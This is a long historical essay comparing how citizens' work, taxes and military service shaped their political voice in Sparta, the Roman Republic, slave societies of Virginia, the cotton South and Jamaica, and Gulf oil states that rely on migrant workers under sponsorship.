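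In Herodotus, a former Spartan king says Sparta had about 8,000 citizens in 480 BC. By 371 BC it may have had little more than 1,000. That year Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra, and 400 of the 700 citizens in the Spartan army died. Aristotle wrote a few decades later that Sparta had fewer than 1,000 citizens, though its land could support 30,000 infantry. He blamed the concentration of land through inheritance and dowries. He also noted that Spartans who could not pay for their communal meals lost their citizenship, while Crete paid for such meals from public funds.

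An earthquake around 464 BC and decades of war also killed many Spartans. But other states recovered from such losses, and Sparta could have lowered the dues or admitted new citizens. Instead it filled the gaps in its armies with allies, men from the surrounding towns, and helots freed to fight, none of whom got a vote in Sparta.

Around 399 BC Cinadon, one of the men who had lost Spartan citizenship, planned a revolt. Xenophon says that Cinadon took a possible recruit to the marketplace and asked him to count the citizens. There were a king, the ephors, the elders and about 40 others, among more than 4,000 non-citizens. Cinadon claimed that they would gladly eat the citizens raw. The recruit informed the ephors, who arrested Cinadon before the revolt began.

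Some Spartans lost their standing as citizens because it depended on income from land that helots farmed, and richer citizens were accumulating that land. Helots had not taken their jobs, since citizens had never had any. Sparta's system protected only those who remained citizens.

Dependence on helot labour also left Sparta exposed if the helots ever got outside help. In the winter of 370–369 BC the Theban general Epaminondas marched into the region, freed Messenia and founded a city for its people. Former helots became citizens of their own state. Sparta lost much of its best farmland, and citizens whose estates lay there lost the food they had used for their dues. By the 240s BC, Plutarch says, only about 700 citizens were left, of whom perhaps 100 owned land. When King Agis IV proposed to cancel debts and share out the land, his opponents had him executed.

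### Slaves and small farmers in Roman Italy

Roman armies captured huge numbers of people in the second century BC. The Roman historian Livy says they enslaved 150,000 in a single operation in Epirus, in north-western Greece, in 167 BC. Many captives ended up on Italian farms, and historians have long disagreed about what happened to the citizens already there.

The best-known account of how slaves displaced Rome's small farmers is Keith Hopkins's *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978). Rome conscripted small farmers for years at a time. Rich men grew richer from conquest and invested the money in Italian land, which they worked with slaves. Families who had lost their farms moved to the cities or to new settlements, and the growing urban population bought the estates' produce. Hopkins argued that peasant soldiers had in effect captured the slaves who replaced them. He estimated that by the time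 of Augustus, the first emperor, about two million of Italy's six million people were slaves.

Some ancient writers describe much the same thing. Sallust wrote that powerful neighbours drove soldiers' parents and children from their homes, but he was a partisan of Julius Caesar, writing about a century later. The essay *Sowing Decay* notes that the Greek historians Appian and Plutarch repeated the charge of force but also mentioned families who sold willingly.

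Nathan Rosenstein challenged Hopkins's first step in *Rome at War* (2004). A small farm could not keep several grown sons busy all year. Rosenstein argued that Roman men married late, so the army mostly took unmarried sons whose families could spare them, and long wars need not have ruined the family farms. The shortage of land in the 130s BC came largely from population growth, as families divided small farms among their heirs.

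The census figures don't settle whether the free population was shrinking. Rome counted 910,000 citizens in 70 BC and 4,063,000 in 28 BC, and extending citizenship to northern Italy explains only part of the increase. Italy's free population may have barely grown over two centuries if Augustus counted women and children for the first time, but it grew enormously if he counted only men, as before. Luuk de Ligt (2012) argued that even the lower population estimate allows for some growth after Hannibal's war. Alessandro Launaro (2011) compared archaeological surveys from across Italy and found that many small farms survived alongside the big estates. Walter Scheidel has lowered the estimated number of slaves to between 1 and 1.5 million.

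Slaves probably displaced many citizens in some districts, especially near Rome, without replacing the peasantry as a whole. Rome is therefore a weaker case of displacement than Hopkins suggests. The change in what citizens paid is clearer.

### The tax that Romans stopped paying

Until 167 BC Rome paid its infantry through a levy on citizens' property, the *tributum*. The state demanded it in years of war, which was almost every year. The rate was low, perhaps 0.2 to 0.46% of a family's property, according to estimates Tan cites in *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic* (2022).

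Rome had hardly any officials to collect the money for its soldiers' pay, so rich landowners in each district, the *tribuni aerarii*, paid the soldiers out of their own estates and then recovered the money from their neighbours. The consuls and the senate could declare a war, but they couldn't pay for one without these men. Smaller farmers had some influence over the landowners, because a landowner who cheated would lose the respect of people he dealt with every day.

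Livy reports that people were withholding the levy within a few years of its introduction in 406 BC. At the time, a closed group of families, the patricians, held nearly all the high offices. No plebeian, as everyone outside the group was called, had held one since 422. In 401 plebeian leaders blocked the tax during a war, and four of the six commanders for the next year were plebeians. A law opened the consulship, the highest regular office, to plebeians from 366 BC. Livy wrote almost 400 years after the first boycott, so the details may be wrong. If they are roughly right, this is an example of tax bargaining, but it mainly benefited rich plebeians who wanted office.

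After Rome conquered Macedon, plunder and foreign revenue filled the treasury, and in 167 BC the senate suspended the levy. In *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History* (2011), Tan argues that this left citizens "effectively disenfranchised". They could still vote, but because the ruling class no longer needed their money, they could not stop aristocrats from keeping the profits of empire. Private fortunes outgrew public institutions, and poorer citizens turned to powerful patrons instead of the state. Eventually, rival commanders fought over the state and destroyed it.

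Tan's later article puts more emphasis on the local landowners. In this version, the end of the levy relieved them of a chore, but they also lost status and influence. About thirty years later, rich men outside the senate were pressing for control of the juries that tried senators, and Tan suggests they did so partly to regain a public role. This makes the argument more plausible for the rich than for the poor. A man with hardly any land had paid hardly any tax, so he had little to withhold even before 167 BC.

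Monson thinks common citizens' cooperation as taxpayers and soldiers gave them some leverage over those who gained most from Rome's victories. They had less leverage in elections. The assembly that elected consuls sorted citizens into 193 voting groups by wealth, and the richest groups voted first, so the result was often clear before the poor had voted.

### The Gracchi and the grain dole

Untaxed Roman citizens still won several reforms, which suggests that they had not lost their power. Between 139 and 131 BC Romans introduced secret ballots for elections, most trials and legislation, which made it harder for a patron to check how his dependants voted. In 133 BC Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune (an official elected by the plebeians), proposed to enforce an old limit of about 125 hectares of public land per man and give the rest to poor citizens. The law passed in an assembly where wealth counted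 for much less than in the one that elected consuls. Ten years later, his brother Gaius passed a law that let citizens in Rome buy grain every month at a subsidised price.

The senators' response fits Tan's argument better. A group of them clubbed Tiberius to death in 133 BC, and Gaius died in 121 BC when the consul sent armed men against him. Thousands of the brothers' supporters were also killed. Tan suggests that the ruling class could take a harder line because it no longer relied on citizens' taxes. That is possible, but senators also feared that Tiberius was making himself king, and we cannot test whether they would have acted differently if citizens had still paid the tax.

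The senators killed the Gracchi brothers, but their reforms continued. The land commission carried on for some years. The grain subsidy was less steady, but it became a free ration in 58 BC, and by 46 BC some 320,000 people were receiving it. Citizens in Rome could riot when food ran short, and ambitious politicians wanted their votes. "Effectively disenfranchised" is therefore too strong a description for the century after 167 BC.

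The Gracchi did not propose to tax citizens' property in Italy, as Monson points out, though it was an obvious source of money. People across Roman politics agreed that the money could come from the empire, and Tiberius planned to use the treasure of Pergamon, a kingdom its last ruler had left to Rome. Voters could win a share of foreign revenue more easily than a share of rich Romans' wealth.

Matsusaka (2026) scores the Roman Republic and Athens on two modern indices of democracy, Polity5 and one from the Economist Intelligence Unit. Both count as democracies, though flawed ones, which is another reason not to dismiss Roman voters. Tan avoids calling Rome a democracy because the same few families kept winning office and many voters deferred to them. The scores are also a poor test of Tan's theory because they mainly measure institutions, and Rome's elections and assemblies looked much the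 same in 166 BC as in 168.

The tax came back in 43 BC, during the civil wars after Julius Caesar's murder, when the senate needed money for its armies. It levied 4% on property, with an extra 1% charge on the wealthy. Cicero, who supported the levy, complained that the rich were shamelessly understating what they owned. The senate could do little to stop them because it relied on their cooperation. So wealthy taxpayers still had leverage after more than a century without the tax.

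That leverage worked only against a government unwilling to use enough force. Three commanders, including the future emperor Augustus, took over later that year. They published lists of enemies, including Cicero, then killed them and seized their property. In 42 BC they ordered 1,400 of the richest women to declare their wealth for taxation. Hortensia, an orator's daughter, led a crowd of women into the forum to ask why they should pay when they had no share in government. Onlookers sided with the women, and the commanders reduced the number liable for the tax but did not offer women a share in government.

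### The generals' soldiers

Roman citizens kept fighting after they stopped paying direct tax. For centuries most soldiers had owned at least a little property, and the landless had mainly rowed in the fleet. By the end of the second century BC, generals had begun to recruit poor citizens with promises of money and land. Gaius Marius did so openly in 107 BC. Many historians now describe a gradual change to a professional army, though earlier historians credited Marius with creating one all at once.

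A poor soldier needed land when he left the army, and the senate did not reliably provide it, but his general might. In 88 BC the commander Sulla led an army against Rome after political rivals tried to take away his command, and most of his ordinary soldiers followed. Caesar did much the same in 49 BC. These soldiers had great leverage because no general could win without them, but they used it to get pay and farms from their general.

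Roman aristocrats had long feared something like this. After Scipio spent almost a decade in command and defeated Hannibal, his peers tightened the limits on repeated office-holding and eventually hounded him into retirement. Tan presents autocracy, rather than revolt from below, as the great threat to Rome's ruling class. The old limits were hard to keep in an empire that stretched from Spain to Syria, because distant wars needed long commands. Those commands alone might have brought the Republic down, whatever citizens paid in tax.

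Augustus made the army permanent, with fixed terms of service and a bonus on discharge. In AD 6 he introduced taxes on inheritances and sales to pay the bonuses. Citizens in Italy were thus paying for the army again, but they did not regain their old political influence. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved the choice of senior officials from the people's assemblies to the senate. Tacitus says that the people only grumbled. Citizens had won the grain ration through their votes, and about 200,000 men continued to receive it long after voting had stopped mattering.

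### What citizens still supplied

| | Work | Money | Armed force | Political voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, about 450–322 BC | Most citizens worked, alongside slaves | Mainly from the rich, silver, trade and, until 404, tribute | Citizens fought on land and rowed with slaves and foreigners | Broad among male citizens until defeat by Macedonia |
| Sparta, about 480–240 BC | None; helots farmed | Mess dues from helot harvests | Citizens led an army that relied more and more on others | Survived for a shrinking number |
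| Rome before 167 BC | Most citizens farmed | Property levy in wartime | Mostly citizens with some property, alongside allies | Elections that favoured the rich |
| Rome, 167–49 BC | Many still farmed, with more slaves around them | Very little direct tax | More and more poor citizens, loyal to generals | Real but violent, ending in rule by generals |

Whether citizens worked does not explain these outcomes well. Spartans kept a vote even though they did no productive work, and most Romans lost theirs even though they probably went on working. Taxes are only a slightly better explanation, because poor Athenians paid very little and had more say than Roman farmers who paid the levy.

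Military service fits the pattern more closely, since in all three states the men with a vote were also the men the state needed in war. But poor Romans were still fighting when the Republic fell, so service alone did not protect them. It also mattered whom the soldiers depended on. An Athenian general faced re-election every year and a jury of ordinary citizens if he failed, and the city paid his crews. Sulla's men looked to Sulla for their reward, and after he won, he settled tens of thousands of them on land he had confiscated from other citizens.

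## Did slavery in the Americas make free people more equal or less powerful?

Roman slavery probably pushed some small farmers off their land. In colonial Virginia, slavery may have helped poor white men get land and, with it, a say in government. But by the 1850s, slaves were competing with landless whites for work in the cotton states. In Jamaica, the free minority eventually gave up its elected assembly.

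Enslaved people were a majority in some slave societies in the Americas but not in others. Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* puts their share of Virginia's population at 39% in 1790 and 31% in 1860. South Carolina's share rose from 43% to 57% over the same period, and Mississippi's was 55% in 1860. *Jamaica's black and coloured slave owners* (Bertram, 2017) quotes an estimate that in 1833, shortly before emancipation, 311,000 of Jamaica's roughly 370,000 people (84%) were slaves and only 16,600 were white.

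### How slavery helped Virginia's small farmers

Virginia's tobacco planters first relied on English servants, who worked for several years to pay off their passage. Many died before their terms ended. As death rates fell, more lived to become free, but rich men had already taken much of the good land. Edmund Morgan's *Slavery and Freedom* (1972) describes how much the planters feared these poor, armed and mostly single men. In 1670 the assembly limited voting to landholders and householders. The law also let masters keep servants for longer. A servant who killed a hog owed an extra year to its owner and another to the informer, who was often also the owner. One master got six extra years from a servant who had killed three hogs worth about thirty shillings.

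In 1676 Nathaniel Bacon, a rich planter, led many of the discontented freedmen against the Indians and then against the governor, and burned the capital. Over the following decades planters switched to African slaves. Morgan attributes the switch mainly to economics, because once workers lived longer, a slave for life was a better investment than a servant for a few years. By 1700 slaves made up half of the labour force in Surry County, the only county where historians could work out the numbers.

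As planters bought more slaves, they brought in fewer English servants, so fewer poor freedmen came looking for land each year. The freedmen already in Virginia could more easily get a farm, and perhaps a slave or two. Slaves mainly displaced English people who would otherwise have crossed the Atlantic, rather than whites already in the colony.

Small farmers also gained politically. Between 1680 and 1720 power shifted from the governor's council, made up of the colony's largest landowners, to the elected House of Burgesses, whose members had closer ties to ordinary farmers. The assembly restricted how masters could punish white servants, but excused a master who accidentally beat a slave to death. In 1723 it took the vote from free Black men. In Morgan's summary, "the rights of Englishmen were preserved by destroying the rights of Africans".

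Morgan thought the planters bought the cheapest labour they could get and did not plan the political benefits that followed. The historian Theodore Allen, who wrote *They Would Have Destroyed Me* (1975), saw a deliberate effort to stop poor whites from siding with slaves. The two accounts predict much the same laws, so we can't tell from the laws alone which is right.

It is also hard to tell how much of the farmers' gain came from slavery, because the frontier became safer in the same decades and opened up more land. White farmers did not need slavery to gain influence, since small farmers had a strong political voice in New England, where there were few slaves. Morgan claims only that in a colony of large plantations, slavery let the rich keep their estates without having to suppress a large class of poor whites. Even then, the poorest whites gained little formal power, as Virginia kept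 a property requirement for voting until 1851.

### Votes for white men

Other slave states went further. Mississippi's constitution of 1832 dropped property requirements for voting and holding office, and let voters elect judges. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate in 1848 that the South's great division was between white and black rather than rich and poor, and that even poor whites belonged to "the upper class". The sociologist Pierre van den Berghe later described the American South and South Africa as *Herrenvolk* democracies, from the German for "master race". In such a system, only members of the ruling race choose the government that everyone has to obey.

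Slaveholders had a practical reason to keep poor whites on their side. The proslavery writer George Fitzhugh, whom Allen quotes, said that poor whites "constitute our militia and our police". They rode in the patrols that stopped slaves on the roads at night. In Mississippi slaves outnumbered free people, so planters could hardly have done without this help. Poor whites therefore had some leverage even where planters didn't need their labour.

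White Southerners also gained power in national politics. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of a state's slaves counted toward its seats in the House of Representatives. Slaves made up 55% of Mississippi's population in 1860, so the population used to allocate its seats was about 1.7 times its free population. The extra seats went to the whole state, but slaveholders were much more likely than their neighbours to hold office.

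The historian Ralph Wooster used census records to count the state legislators who owned slaves in 1860. The table shows his figures alongside the shares of free families that owned slaves, taken from Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*.

| State, 1860 | Free families owning slaves | State legislators owning slaves |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 26% | About 67% |
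| South Carolina | 46% | About 82% |
| Mississippi | 49% | About 73% |

South Carolina's rules openly favoured the rich. A man needed 500 acres and ten slaves, or real estate worth £150, to represent his own district in the lower house. The legislature, rather than the voters, chose the governor and the state's presidential electors. Mississippi had no such rules, but its voters still elected mostly slaveholders. Nationally, slaveholders from Virginia held the presidency for 32 of the first 36 years, according to the publisher's description of Morgan's *American Slavery, American Freedom*.

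Legislators were richer than their voters in the free states too, and a farmer without slaves might have been happy to vote for a neighbour who owned some. So the table doesn't prove that slaveholders ignored other whites. We also need to know what other whites got from these governments.

### Poor whites in the cotton states

Many free whites gained very little from slavery, according to Keri Leigh Merritt's *Masterless Men* (2017). As world demand for cotton grew in the 1840s and 1850s, planters bought more slaves and needed fewer white labourers. Many poor whites could not find steady work or earn a living wage. In *Poor Whites and the Labor Crisis in the Slave South* (2017), Merritt estimates that about a third of whites in the cotton belt owned neither land nor slaves. Many small landholders had lost their farms because of the Panic of 1837, a financial crisis.

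Morgan found nearly the reverse in early Virginia, but the two accounts are compatible. Around 1700, slaves took the place of future immigrants while poor whites were getting land. By 1850, good cotton land was expensive, and slaves were doing work that landless whites wanted. Slavery could therefore help one generation of poor whites and hurt another. Two-thirds of cotton-belt whites still had land or slaves, and slave labour added to the workforce without displacing most of them.

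A strike in Richmond, Virginia, in 1847 showed how slavery could weaken white workers' bargaining power. Skilled white ironworkers at the Tredegar company went on strike because the owner, Joseph Anderson, planned to use slaves in skilled jobs. Anderson dismissed the strikers and went ahead with the plan. The men could vote in some elections or hope to do so soon, but that didn't help them against an employer who could force enslaved people to do their jobs.

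White schooling was also worse in the South. In the 1850 census, about one in five native-born white adults in the slave states could not read and write, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in New England. Rich planters could hire tutors and had little reason to pay for other people's schools. Slavery can't explain the whole gap. Scattered farms also made schools expensive to run, and North Carolina built a fairly good public school system in the 1850s while it was still a slave state.

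Whites who blamed slavery for all this could not safely say so. Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, wrote *The Impending Crisis of the South* in 1857 to persuade non-slaveholders to abolish slavery. He thought they lived in a "second degree of slavery", a phrase quoted in History News Network's *Poor Whites and Slavery in the Antebellum South*. In 1860 a North Carolina court sentenced a preacher, Daniel Worth, to a year in prison for circulating the book. White men there could vote freely on many subjects but couldn't campaign freely against slavery, the issue that most affected their wages. Merritt argues in *Poor Whites Have Been Written out of History* (2019) that Southern elites were terrified of an alliance between poor whites and black workers.

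In *The Political Economy of the Cotton South* (1978), the economic historian Gavin Wright measured inequality among white farmers. He used a sample of more than 5,000 farms from the 1860 census, matched to the census lists of slaveholders. Slaveholders owned 90% to 95% of the region's agricultural wealth and were, on average, more than ten times as rich as farmers without slaves. The share of white Southern families that owned slaves fell from about 36% in 1830 to about 25% in 1860.

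Much of the slaveholders' wealth was the market price of the people they owned, so part of that gap exists by definition. The sample also can't show how unequal white Southerners would have been without slavery, and some Northern cities were very unequal too. But it does show that the equality Calhoun described did not extend to property.

### What voters could tax

White voters who owned no slaves could in theory have used their majority to tax slave ownership heavily and spend the money on schools. Robin Einhorn's *American Taxation, American Slavery* (2006) argues that slaveholders saw this danger from colonial times onwards and tried to keep governments too weak to threaten them. Governments were both stronger and more democratic where most people were free. In the South, weak government protected the liberty to own people, so Einhorn disputes the familiar idea that Americans kept taxes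 low out of a love of liberty.

One method was the uniformity clause, a rule in a state constitution requiring all property to be taxed at the same rate. This prevented voters from taxing slaves at a higher rate than other property. A farmer who wanted to double the tax on a planter's slaves would have had to double the tax on his own fields as well.

Virginia favoured slaveholders even more. Its constitution of 1851 finally let nearly all white men vote, but it also limited how they could tax slaves. It exempted slaves under twelve and taxed each older slave as land worth $300, whatever the slave's market price. If a planter owned a man who would sell for $1,200 and a neighbour owned a farm worth $1,200, the neighbour paid four times as much tax on the farm as the planter paid on the man. Poor white men thus gained the vote but could not use it to tax much of the planters' wealth. The planters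 were rather like Acemoglu's landowners, who let everyone vote but still decide economic policy.

The limit lasted ten years. In 1861, as Virginia prepared to leave the Union, its convention agreed to tax slaves at their full value. Western Virginians, who owned few slaves, had demanded this for decades. Slaveholders gave way when they badly needed the westerners' loyalty in a war, though much of the west stayed with the Union and became West Virginia.

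Slavery does not explain all American resistance to tax. Commonplace's *Taxing the House Divided*, a review of Einhorn's book, notes that Northern and Western states copied the uniformity clauses though they had no slavery to protect. The historian Noam Maggor argues in *We Can't Blame the South Alone for Anti-Tax Austerity Politics* (2021) that the strongest resistance to taxation and redistribution came from the Northern ruling class. Neither point undermines Einhorn's account of why Southern planters feared majorities.

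### Jamaica's assembly votes to abolish itself

Jamaica had too few whites for a democracy like the American South's. In 1833 they made up under 5% of the population, and free people of mixed race and free black people outnumbered them by more than two to one. Planters needed allies among these free people, some of whom owned slaves, and in 1830 the island's assembly gave them the same legal rights as whites.

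The assembly was about as strong as a colonial legislature could be. It controlled public money, and its members also collected and spent the revenue, which in Britain was the job of the Crown's ministers. It fought London over slavery for years, until Parliament passed an act in 1833 to abolish slavery. Freed people still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

In 1839, after Jamaica's assembly had refused to do business in a dispute over prisons, the British government introduced a bill to suspend it. Jamaica's planters and their allies in London fought hard to keep the assembly. In *The Speech of Mr. Serjeant Merewether*, a lawyer arguing against the bill protested that it "at once annihilates the whole constitution of Jamaica". The bill passed the House of Commons by only five votes, the prime minister briefly resigned, and the government dropped the plan.

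A quarter of a century later, the assembly still represented very few people. Earl Russell, by then prime minister, told the House of Lords that only 2,000 of about 450,000 people, fewer than one in 200, were on the voting lists, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's proceedings. But land was cheap, and freed people were buying small farms, so more of them were starting to meet the property requirement.

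The assembly still passed harsh laws, including bills in early 1865 that made taking small amounts of sugar cane punishable by whipping, or by a return to apprenticeship for those under sixteen. The National Archives' *The Morant Bay Rebellion, October 1865* describes how the anger turned into revolt in the parish of St Thomas-in-the-East. On 7 October, magistrates at Morant Bay fined a boy and charged him much more in court costs. A spectator told him not to pay them, and a fight with the police followed. When the magistrates tried to arrest Paul Bogle, a Baptist preacher, for his part in it, Bogle marched to the courthouse with hundreds of people. The crowd threw stones, the militia opened fire, and the crowd burned the courthouse and killed eighteen men.

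Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law. Over the next few weeks, his forces killed 469 black Jamaicans, flogged 600 and burned a thousand houses. Eyre also had George William Gordon arrested in Kingston, where martial law did not apply, and shipped to Morant Bay. Gordon, a mixed-race member of the assembly who had spoken up for the poor, had been a slave until he was ten. A court-martial convicted him on flimsy evidence, and he was hanged.

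On 7 November, Eyre asked Jamaica's legislature to abolish itself. The assembly first proposed a new council, with some members appointed by the Crown and others elected by men who owned a lot of property. London had made clear that it would accept more power, and The Spectator reported in January 1866 that Eyre had then proposed handing all legislative authority to the Queen. The assembly agreed, and Parliament approved the change in 1866, ending about two hundred years of representative government in Jamaica.

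### Why the assembly gave up its power

Earl Grey, a former colonial secretary, told the Lords that the assembly's "political suicide" did not surprise him. Black Jamaicans were slowly acquiring property and votes, he said, and before long "the political ascendancy would have passed out of the hands of the whites". J. A. Froude gave the same explanation in *The English in the West Indies* (1888). The assembly could have survived only by admitting many more black voters, and its members chose to abolish it instead. They said they feared that Jamaica would go the way of Haiti, where slaves had overthrown their masters.

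Both men were biased in favour of Crown rule. Grey had quarrelled with the assembly for years, and both he and Froude believed that black Jamaicans were not yet fit to govern. But the assembly's first proposal supports their account. It would have kept some elected seats and reserved the vote for richer men. The members accepted having no elected seats only when that option disappeared. They seem to have wanted a small electorate, but to have preferred none to a large one.

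Assembly members also had other reasons to support the change. Thomas (2025), a curator at the National Museum Jamaica, writes that the assembly no longer believed it could keep order. Its finances were in a terrible state. Stephen Cave, an MP with long ties to the colony, told the Commons that planters needed more labour and that the assembly had blocked the immigration that would have supplied it (Hansard). Mauritius had brought in 313,538 workers since 1843, and Jamaica only 18,569. Planters could reasonably expect a Crown government to bring in more. So some members might have voted for the change even if no black Jamaican had been close to getting a vote.

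Barbados provides a rough comparison. It had no spare land, so freed people found it much harder to buy farms and qualify to vote. Its planters felt less threatened and kept their elected assembly, while most of Britain's other Caribbean sugar colonies later gave theirs up. That fits Grey's explanation, though Barbados also had a larger white population and a healthier sugar industry.

Jamaica's planters lost their legal power but kept their estates, their connections in London and the protection of British troops, so the word "suicide" overstates what they gave up. The governor could also appoint them to the new council. Black Jamaicans, however, lost an institution they might soon have controlled. The economist Christian Dippel concludes that such constitutional changes helped bring lasting oligarchy, weak government and poor public services to the Caribbean. Jamaica regained some elected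 seats in 1884, but most adults could not vote until 1944.

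## What happens to citizens who live on oil and foreign workers?

Citizens are an even smaller share of Qatar's private-sector workforce than white people were of Jamaica's population. The Gulf Research Center's *GCC*, which covers the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, reports that non-nationals made up 99.4% of Qatar's private-sector labour force in 2024, leaving about 10,000 Qataris among nearly 1.8 million workers. The non-national share was 95.8% in Kuwait and 79.7% in Saudi Arabia, but 2.4 million Saudi citizens work for private employers. Non-nationals here include stateless people, even those born in the country. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) depend most on oil and foreign workers, though the UAE publishes no comparable total.

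### Oil income paid as salaries

Most working citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have government jobs. Michael Herb's *The Wages of Oil* (2015) puts the share at about 90%, counting jobs at state-owned companies. The share was 92% in Qatar in 2010 and 88% in the UAE in 2008. About 20% of working Kuwaitis had private-sector jobs, but the state paid part of the salary for many of them.

All three are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and need little tax from their citizens. Their governments provide free health care and education, cheap electricity and help with housing. They mostly don't hand out cash, so a government salary is the main way a citizen gets a personal share of the oil money. Herb quotes a Kuwaiti researcher who called the bureaucracy a "respectable, and apparently modern means of distributing part of the 'loot'".

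In Kuwait, citizens who want a government job register with a government commission, and newspapers print the names of those who get one. Between 1999 and 2006, about 98,000 eligible people applied and 78,000 received a job. The number of new jobs depends on how many people graduate, not on how much work there is. There are stories of new employees arriving to find no tasks and no desk. The average Kuwaiti government employee earned roughly $36,000 a year in 2007–08, tax free. In the UAE, a minister estimated in 2006 that government staff worked 180 days a year, compared with 275 in the private sector.

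So most citizens kept an income, but in many offices their work was not needed. Other public jobs are necessary, since citizens also teach, treat patients and run oilfields. Not every citizen gets a share. Almost all the Kuwaitis whom the commission turned down between 1999 and 2003 were women with a high school education or less.

### How sponsorship works

Foreigners in the Gulf work under *kafala*, or sponsorship, which makes their right to stay depend on a local sponsor, usually the employer. The rules differ between countries and have changed over time. In an invented example, Bikash, an electrician from Nepal, takes a job with a building firm in Qatar in 2010. The firm gets government permission to bring him in and becomes his sponsor. To take a better job, he needs the firm's written consent, known as a No Objection Certificate. He also needs its permission to fly home. If he walks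 out because the firm hasn't paid him, it can report him as a runaway, and the police can detain and deport him. He borrowed money to pay a recruiter, so going home early could leave him poorer than when he set out.

Sponsoring foreign workers can bring citizens money as well as low-paid builders and maids. Some sponsors bring in people they have no job for and charge them for the visa, which is illegal but common. For decades, a foreigner who wanted to open a business usually needed a local partner to own at least 51% of it, and some partners collected a fee for little more than signing the papers.

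The sponsor also does some of the state's policing. *Reconceptualizing Noncitizen Labor Rights in the Persian Gulf* (Boodrookas 2021) describes how this began in Bahrain in the late 1920s, when British officials let the captains of pearling boats bring in foreign crews if the captains took responsibility for getting them out at the end of the season. Modern sponsors, including households that employ a maid, have a similar duty, so the state needs fewer officials to keep track of foreigners.

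Boodrookas argues that most citizens gain much less from foreign labour than people assume. The biggest winners are large merchants, landlords, construction magnates and foreign companies. Cheap foreign labour also holds down private-sector wages and gives firms little reason to hire citizens, which adds to youth unemployment. A Kuwaiti with a government post may barely notice Bikash's low wages, but they are a problem for one who is still waiting for a post.

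### From oil strikes to deportable workers

Gulf citizens once did much of the oil industry's manual work, and they went on strike. In October 1953 about 13,000 Saudis stopped work at Aramco, the American-owned company that ran the country's oilfields, after the government arrested their leaders. They won better pay but no union, and after more protests in 1956 King Saud banned strikes. In Bahrain a movement of Sunni and Shia citizens called a general strike in December 1954 and demanded an elected assembly and the right to form unions. Two years later the ruler arrested its leaders, and Britain sent three of them to Saint Helena.

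Sponsorship spread through the region in the same years. Kuwait adopted a version in 1949, Saudi Arabia in 1952 and Qatar in 1955. Boodrookas recounts that the American-owned Bahrain Petroleum Company lobbied for easier deportation to break up labour organising. Local employers found that the threat of deportation kept wages low and workers obedient.

A shortage of workers is a simpler explanation for hiring abroad than a plan by rulers to take away their own citizens' leverage. The UAE had only about 200,000 citizens in 1975, children included, and after oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 its rulers wanted to build far more than so few people could. Many citizens also left private work willingly for easier and better-paid government jobs. The dates don't fit such a plan very well, because sponsorship in Bahrain began before anyone had found oil there, and the Saudi rules came a year before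 the Aramco strike. In addition, a company could use deportation against foreign workers but not against citizens.

A strike is harder to win if the employer can deport half the strikers, and some Kuwaiti citizens saw this in the 1960s and 1970s. Trade unions there fought for foreigners to have the protection of labour law and join the unions as equal members. Reformers also wanted a permanent residence visa that needed no sponsor. The government repressed the campaign and brought in more temporary workers. By the 1970s it was defending sponsorship against citizens who said the system weakened them, though nobody has shown that rulers designed it for that purpose.

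The rulers could also replace hundreds of thousands of foreign workers. Saudi Arabia withdrew Yemenis' special right to live there without a sponsor in 1990, after Yemen failed to back the campaign against Iraq, and perhaps 800,000 people had to leave. After the Gulf War, Kuwait expelled or refused to readmit most of its roughly 400,000 Palestinians. Both economies recovered with workers from elsewhere, mainly Asia.

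### Why migrants' strikes have not made them members

Foreign workers have also gone on strike, and some of the strikes in the early 2000s involved tens of thousands of people, according to Boodrookas. In July 2008 thousands of cleaners in Kuwait, mostly Bangladeshis, stopped work over low and unpaid wages. The government deported about 1,000 of them and set a minimum wage for cleaners of 40 dinars a month, about $150 at the time. The strike improved pay for the cleaners who stayed, but the deportations removed many of those who might have led another.

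The cleaners were asking for wages, not citizenship, which citizens have strong reasons to refuse them. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). If oil provided $30,000 a year for each citizen, making every resident a citizen would cut that to $10,000. The new citizens would also outnumber the old ones by two to one and could outvote them. An employer can raise wages without changing who shares the oil money or who votes.

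After 1991, some Kuwaiti politicians campaigned to give citizenship to the Bidoon, stateless residents who mostly come from northern tribes and whose name is Arabic for "without", and they nearly succeeded. But the Bidoon had two advantages that foreign workers, such as cleaners from Bangladesh, lacked. They had lived in the region since before its modern borders existed, and some had relatives who were citizens and could vote.

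Since 2018 several Gulf states have made it easier for foreigners to leave a bad employer. Qatar dropped exit permits for most workers, and in 2020 it let workers change jobs without a No Objection Certificate from their employer. It then set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month. In 2021 Saudi Arabia let many foreigners, but not domestic workers, change jobs without their employer's consent after a year. But in July 2025 Kuwait began requiring foreigners in the private sector to get their employer's permission before leaving the country.

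Writing in 2021, when some of the new laws were only months old, Boodrookas doubted that the reforms would change much, because sponsorship is only one of several controls. A worker who may legally change jobs can still find it hard to stay in the country without a job, and governments rarely punish employers who break the rules. The right to leave a firm that doesn't pay him would improve Bikash's welfare and bargaining power. But none of these reforms gave foreign workers a vote or a realistic route to citizenship.

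### Kuwait's parliament and the UAE's rulers

Kuwait and the UAE have similar economies, but until 2024 their citizens had very different amounts of political voice. Kuwait's National Assembly could question ministers and force them out, and the constitution required its approval of the crown prince. In January 2006 it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to take his oath. The UAE's rulers let about 6,600 hand-picked citizens elect half of the advisory Federal National Council in 2006 and nearly 400,000 in 2023, but the council still can't block a law.

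In *Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009), Herb argues that this difference affected how the two governments used their money. In most countries voters care whether private firms do well, because the firms employ them and pay taxes. In Kuwait the firms mostly employed foreigners and paid little tax. A new hotel would bring profits to its owner and jobs to people from abroad, but a Kuwaiti civil servant might notice only more traffic. Kuwaiti voters had much more to gain from government jobs and salaries, so they elected people who protected both. The Middle East Institute's *Kuwait's fractious politics undermine much needed fiscal measures* describes members of parliament strongly resisting reform of public employment.

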